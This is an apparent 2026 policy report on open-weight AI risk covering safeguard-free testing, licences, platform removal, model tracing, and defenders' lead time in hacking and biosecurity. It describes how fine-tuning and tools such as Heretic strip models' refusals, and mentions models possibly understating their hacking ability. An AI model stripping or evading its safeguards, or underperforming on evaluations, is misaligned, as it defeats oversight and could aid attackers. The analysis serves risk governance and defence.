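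OpenAI is no longer the only developer to have tested an open-weight release without safeguards. Before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested their abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a fully open multilingual model, describes a similar step. The model's developers suppressed the internal signals that cause refusals in every version they were considering for release, and gave outside evaluators access to the results.

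These tests are less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to stop refusing, but OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines says its models are not at the frontier, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows Inkling behind GLM-5.2 on most of the tests given to both. OpenAI's study therefore still appears to be the only one in which the developer of a leading open-weight model trained it for harmful skills and published the results. The UK AISI / CAISI test of Kimi K3 covered some of the hacking skills that OpenAI tested, but governments ran it and did not fine-tune the model.

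Meta took a weaker approach in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares a programming model with 32 billion weights to three other open-weight models. The model solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles, against 11 for gpt-oss, and Meta concluded that releasing it would add no significant risk. But Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language models. It says it plans to include this in future. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a puzzle instead of solving it, perhaps because of their safety training, so some low scores may understate what the models can do.

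Attackers no longer need the expertise that Meta assumed they lacked. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a free tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, strips a model's refusals with a single command. People uploaded about 89 newly stripped models a month to Hugging Face before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

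A licence can ban some uses of a model. Meta's Llama licence lists banned uses, as do the Responsible AI Licenses used by the research project BigScience and others. Google publishes its list for Gemma separately. Chae and colleagues found a policy of this kind in the cards or licences of 106 of the 500 models they examined. About 61% of the 500 had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use.

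Some custom licences protect the developer's business rather than the public. Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Using Kimi K2 to write malware does not breach that condition.

Usually only the developer can enforce a licence, and Chae and colleagues describe several obstacles to doing so. A list of banned uses on a website binds users only if they agreed to it or had fair notice of it, and American courts have often refused to enforce terms that users could read only by following a link. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences do not mention it. Most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, which grants such broad rights that it probably overrides any separate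 ban.

It is also legally unclear whether anyone owns the weights. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author, and a court might decide that numbers produced by automatic training have none. A developer could still sue someone who had accepted its terms as a contract, but might not be able to sue someone who got the file from a third party. In either case, the developer would first have to learn about the misuse.

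A licence can do little to prevent or punish misuse, as the best-known alleged breach shows. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people in China used Llama models for military purposes. Suing people connected to a foreign military would have been difficult. No court appears to have penalised anyone for using an open-weight model in a way its licence forbids.

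Use restrictions still influence companies that have lawyers and could lose assets. They can also give a hosting platform a reason to remove a model. Chae and colleagues propose standard lists of banned uses, licences written for model weights, and cards listing which other models a model was trained from. These changes would make the rules clearer for honest users but would not solve the problem of detecting violations. Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload it again often do not carry over the original terms.

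### What hosting platforms can remove

Once the weights are public, platforms have more practical power than developers. Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that people must share contact details, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval before downloading it. The platform also has content rules and can delete files and accounts. Gating keeps a record of who downloaded the original but does not affect copies they upload elsewhere.

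10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models that people had stripped of safeguards and published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. Most repackagers compress a model or convert it to a format that runs easily on home computers. The count has a wide margin of error because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked a sample by hand. It also leaves out other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

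Deleting an original achieves little when copies exist. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, usually under other people's accounts. Suppose that a platform finds and deletes any given file 90% of the time. If a model exists as an original and two copies, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

The most popular models are harder to remove because they have more copies. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 stripped models, and other users made about 1,800 copies of them, or roughly nine each. With an original and nine copies to find, the chance that at least one file survives is 65%. The platform also cannot remove copies on other sites or on people's disks.

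Platforms could have more effect by acting against the repackagers. More than 1,000 accounts produced the stripped models, and 61% of them published only one. But three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, although other copies of those models remain elsewhere.

Convenience seems to matter to the people who build software on stripped models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New applications became more common from mid-2025, as Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a simple command, became easier to use. This growth began months before Heretic multiplied the supply of stripped models. The timing suggests that platforms could discourage some casual misuse by making stripped models harder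 to install, although it does not prove that Ollama caused the growth. A capable criminal group could still convert a model itself.

Broad removal would also take down harmless work. The third-largest repackager, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, and stripped models make up only about 6% of the account's output. 10a Labs judged that three-quarters of the applications could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Some security researchers, for example, need a model that will discuss an attack. A narrower rule against models advertised for fraud, malware or child sexual abuse material would restrict lawful users much less and be easier to defend.

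### Can anyone trace a modified model?

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can also rename it, so to enforce its rules, a platform needs to work out where the model came from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes three kinds of tool for doing this.

A hidden watermark, such as a pattern of tiny changes to the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question, could also help trace a leaked file. But current watermarks that identify a model through its output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model. Stronger watermarks in the weights may survive one of these changes but fail when someone combines several.

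Heritage inference needs no mark. It compares the weights of two models and tests statistically whether someone trained them independently. A single comparison is cheap, but a full family tree of the models on Hugging Face would take millions. A platform with a narrower question has an easier job. If it wanted to know only whether 5,000 new uploads a day came from any of 20 restricted models, it would need

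5,000 × 20 = 100,000 comparisons a day.

Heritage inference still works poorly on models with several parents, and most methods cannot recognise a model distilled from another, because the new model has entirely different weights. The platform would also make so many comparisons that, even if only one in 1,000 wrongly found a match, it would have to investigate about 100 false alarms a day.

A proof of training would let a developer show mathematically that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular set of dangerous documents. This could make claims about data filtering credible without revealing the data. But such a proof currently requires far too much computation for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens.

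Tracing is most useful for business disputes and for public copies. It could show that a company built its product on a model and ignored the licence, or help a customer find out whether a supplier uses Qwen. It rarely helps after an attack, because investigators usually have the damaged computer but not the attacker's model. Even if they recover the model and identify its ancestor, millions of people may have downloaded that ancestor.

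### When do voluntary norms hold?

Companies are most likely to keep a voluntary rule when there are few of them, when outsiders can see a breach, and when someone they depend on cares whether they comply. About ten companies publish open weights at the frontier, so the first condition is met. The second is partly met, because anyone can see whether a lab has published weights and a safety report, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the lab tested thoroughly or set its thresholds honestly.

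The third condition is the weakest. A bank that runs Kimi on its own servers wants to know whether the model leaks data or writes insecure code, but it has much less reason to care whether a stranger uses the same model to attack someone else. An insurer would care if the developer might have to pay the victim, but courts have not settled whether developers are liable in such cases. Investors may worry about scandal, but they also want growth. Governments could supply some of the missing pressure by buying only from labs that publish the results of tests run with the model's safeguards removed.

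Model cards show that a voluntary practice can spread widely when it takes little effort and a dominant platform makes it the default. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019, Hugging Face built them into its site, and by January 2026 almost every popular model had one. But Hugging Face left the sections on risks and limitations optional, and many developers filled them in poorly. Hugging Face could use the same influence to ask every developer of a large model whether it had tested the model with its safeguards removed, and to display the answer.

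A lab gives up far more by refusing to publish a model than by filling in a form. Scientific American suggests that publishing Kimi K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers, a benefit the company would lose by withholding them. A rival may also publish a similar model while a cautious lab holds back. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so they do not show that R1 was as dangerous, but no shared standard required DeepSeek to test for that danger.

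Competition therefore threatens testing and documentation less than it threatens a promise to withhold the weights after a bad result. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the developers of Apertus all tested their models without safeguards and then published them, but none has yet had to show that it would keep such a promise. Z.ai's two-week delay was a concession, but a much smaller one than keeping the weights private.

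Supporters of voluntary standards answer that norms often come before law, as they did with safety policies. Companies promised at Seoul to publish them, many did, and California then made publication compulsory for the largest developers through SB 53. The law also lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published policy, which makes a voluntary promise binding. Lawmakers could borrow from the Z.ai framework in the same way, because it shows that a publisher of frontier weights considers worst-case testing reasonable to ask for.

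California's law omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. It lets each company decide what its policy should say, so a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. The law's compute threshold probably exempts most open-weight models anyway. Voluntary standards have given lawmakers a test to require, but a lab that fails the test still decides whether to publish the model.

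## Can defences be ready before dangerous capabilities become public?

If a developer may publish a model regardless of its test results, everyone else has to be ready for the release. They usually get some warning, because open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders who can use the strongest closed models. How much it helps depends on how quickly they can strengthen defences, since patching a web browser may take days but building up a country's stock of medical supplies may take years.

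### Where the idea comes from

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why there is usually a warning before dangerous capabilities become widespread. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people build models that match earlier ones, but they also let the richest companies build better ones for the same money, so those companies tend to discover dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues call the time before others catch up a "critical period", in which the leading developers should warn governments about these abilities and use their own models to build defences.

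They also warned that publishing a model's weights ends this period at once. In some fields, such as biotechnology, they thought attackers might have such a large advantage that better models would still not help defenders enough. For those fields, they wanted governments to have ways to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers how society could use the time before dangerous capabilities become public. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff addresses harder to find (which the paper calls avoidance), train staff to spot fake emails and limit who may open sensitive files (defence), and prepare to limit the damage after a break-in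 (remedy). Without such measures, the paper argues, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness, so a society that adapts quickly can accept more releases.

### How much is still exposed when the weights come out?

Suppose that a new ability threatens a large number of computers, and that defenders halve the number still unprotected every h months. Open-weight models reach the ability L months after closed ones, defenders start d months late, and a staged release adds s months. When the weights come out, the share still exposed is

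2^(−(L + s − d)/h).

With a lag of six months, a late start of one month and a halving time of two months, the share remaining is 2^(−2.5), or about 18%. A two-month staged release would cut it to about 9%. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, would cut it only to 15%. To reach 5%, the developer would have to wait about three and a half months.

The result depends heavily on the halving time, which varies widely in practice. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, an older study of more than 500 organisations, found that half of all flaws took at least 90 days to fix. Cobalt's *Half Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* cites a halving time of 361 days for internet-facing systems.

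| Halving time | Still exposed with no staged release | Still exposed after a two-month staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 9% |
| 3 months | 31% | 20% |
| 12 months | 75% | 67% |

Exposure also falls more slowly as time passes. At a constant halving time of three months, only 6% of flaws should remain open after a year, but in Cyentia's study 18% did. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports more recent data from the security company Qualys on flaws that attackers were already using. In 2025, 35% of affected installations were still unfixed after 28 days, and about 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near future. If 9% of systems never get a fix and the rest follow the first row of the table, the share exposed is 25% without a staged release and 17% with one.

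Systems that stay exposed include home routers and security cameras whose makers no longer issue updates, hospital scanners that work only with an old version of Windows, and controllers in factories and power stations that operators can rarely switch off. Owners have to isolate or replace these machines, which costs more than installing an update. Even when updates are available, devices can go a long time without them. SecurityWeek reports that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws that Verizon tracked in network-edge devices, such as those that let staff connect from home, during the year covered by Verizon's 2025 report.

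### What defenders did with early access in 2026

The largest test of this strategy so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by the model, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model and fixed in Firefox 148.

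OpenAI supports a similar effort by the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers use OpenAI's models to help the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software on its public dashboard by 2 November. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported. People have to check each finding, write a report and design a fix that breaks nothing else. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

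Outsiders have questioned how much these figures mean. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's published records about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the detailed list included only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, so it also has an interest in the subject.

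The dashboard's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629 in the roughly two months after Garrity's review, about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic does not hear about every fix. Some reports may also turn out to be wrong, which would leave fewer flaws to fix.

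Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, came out about seven months after Project Glasswing began. This means defenders had used up most of their head start while most of the reported open-source flaws remained unfixed, although the match does not show that Kimi can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Companies did better with their own code, largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. Business customers used a Claude security tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

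### A published fix also helps attackers

When a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. The slowest Windows attack took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

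An open-weight model can also turn security fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code, but users had not yet received the update. Software makers can shorten this delay by publishing the code and the update together, but they cannot make users install it.

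Many customers have good reasons to delay updates. Axios notes that technical staff often have to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes a survey of 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon, covering flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Since most of the flaws had not been fully fixed, that median presumably excludes the ones that never were.

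Verizon's data predate the surge in flaws found with AI, so AI did not cause this decline. Abbasi attributes it to volume. Organisations fixed more flaws than ever in 2025, but the number of affected installations had grown nearly eightfold in four years. The load has probably grown since. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations published over 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Mythos Preview. If each new batch of fixes slows down the rest, the halving time gets longer just when defenders need it to be short. Installing fixes automatically is the most direct way to shorten the wait. Qualys, where Abbasi works, recommends this, though it has a commercial interest because it sells tools for managing flaws.

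### Why six months is short in biology

Open-weight models may be about as close behind closed models in biology as in hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which tested knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

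One defence is to stop people from buying the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, or make it themselves with benchtop machines. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones. It can then question or refuse a suspicious order.

On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a mandatory policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers that screen both orders and customers. 王 (2026) describes the policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Science*. Mandatory screening is still regulation, but it applies to DNA sales and leaves developers free to publish models.

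The policy has several gaps. It does not cover American researchers without federal funding, or anyone abroad. It applies only to new benchtop machines, and it requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could get around this by dividing an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can also alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has not received enough money for the work.

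For now, the screening software is a smaller problem than its coverage. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently updated screening programs on dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 units, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent, because AI may produce harmful designs that resemble nothing on a screening list.

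Congress could extend DNA synthesis screening beyond federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* to do this. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and tests by mock attackers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American sales rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

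All this takes much longer than six months. The American policy takes effect in phases over 340 days, so it will not fully apply until October 2027, more than two years after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as able to give novices meaningful help with biological threats. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, because one lax supplier is enough for an attacker who can identify it.

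If screening fails, the next defence is to notice an outbreak early. Health agencies can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and in samples from hospital patients or air travellers. Suppose that infections double every four days. An agency that detects the outbreak two weeks sooner faces

2^(14/4) ≈ 11

times fewer infections. But it can only use the extra time well if hospitals have protective equipment and officials know what to do.

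Vaccines come later still. British and American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but most of the world waited longer for doses. Researchers cannot start on a vaccine for an engineered virus until they know what the virus is, so the lag between closed and open models gives them no head start. Governments can use the lag for general preparations, such as storing masks and reserving factory space, but a country that has neither will struggle to build up both in half a year.

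### Fraud and synthetic media

Defences against fraud and fake media do not depend much on the lag, because criminals already have capable open models. The makers of hosted image and voice generators can label what their models produce, but according to Tse and colleagues, people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove such labels. A bank therefore has to check the payment and the person requesting it, even if the voice on the phone sounds real.

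There is little data on how well such defences work. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls, but this is a single success reported by the model's developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says programs that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage, and calls broader efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies for when detection fails, including investigations of election interference and, in extreme cases, a new vote.

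### What if the head start shrinks or disappears?

The strategy relies on a lag that nobody controls. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability had already fallen by July 2026. In the earlier example, a lag of four months instead of six would raise the share of exposed computers from 18% to 35%. A lag of two months, about how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in general ability when it was released, would raise it to 71%.

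An open-weight model could also become the most capable model. According to eWeek, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 rivalled the best American models in cybersecurity, although Epoch AI's tests did not support this claim. If such a claim were true, defenders would have no stronger closed model to prepare with, and their only head start would be the delay the developer chose. If that delay were two weeks, as Z.ai's was, defenders who took a month to start would not have begun before it ended.

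This is the best argument for keeping some power to delay a release, even in a country with good defences. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare restrictions for abilities that strongly favour attackers, since there may be no time to design them later.

### Who pays, and who prepares last?

Developers that publish weights do not pay for the defences their releases make necessary. Much of the work falls on open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes them as already under unprecedented stress. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programmes that paid people to report flaws, including cURL's, to a backlog of reports. cURL is a widely used data-transfer tool. Anthropic has partnered with a foundation that helps maintainers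 sort through reports. Governments could ask all developers of models with strong hacking abilities to contribute, whether they publish the weights or sell access, because both kinds of model add to the work.

Much of the harm also falls on hospitals. An older study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that healthcare organisations took five times as long to fix flaws as the leading industries. If the halving time were two months in those industries and ten months in hospitals, a six-month lag with a one-month late start would leave 18% of the leading industries' systems exposed and 71% of hospitals'.

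Poorer countries are usually the last to get early access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health systems, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Defenders abroad can also lose access to a closed model overnight, as the US order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed ten days later.

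Early access in rich countries helps others indirectly. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a clinic in Malawi gets the same update as a bank in New York. But nobody in New York will look for flaws in the clinic's own records system. If the clinic's government gets its first strong model when someone publishes the weights, it can only start looking for those flaws on the same day as the attackers. In the formula, d then equals L, and without a staged release every flaw in that system is still unfixed.

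Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh societal resilience before a release, but resilience differs between countries. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure these differences. A developer that looked only at its home market could conclude that defences were ready while hospitals and ministries elsewhere had barely started preparing.
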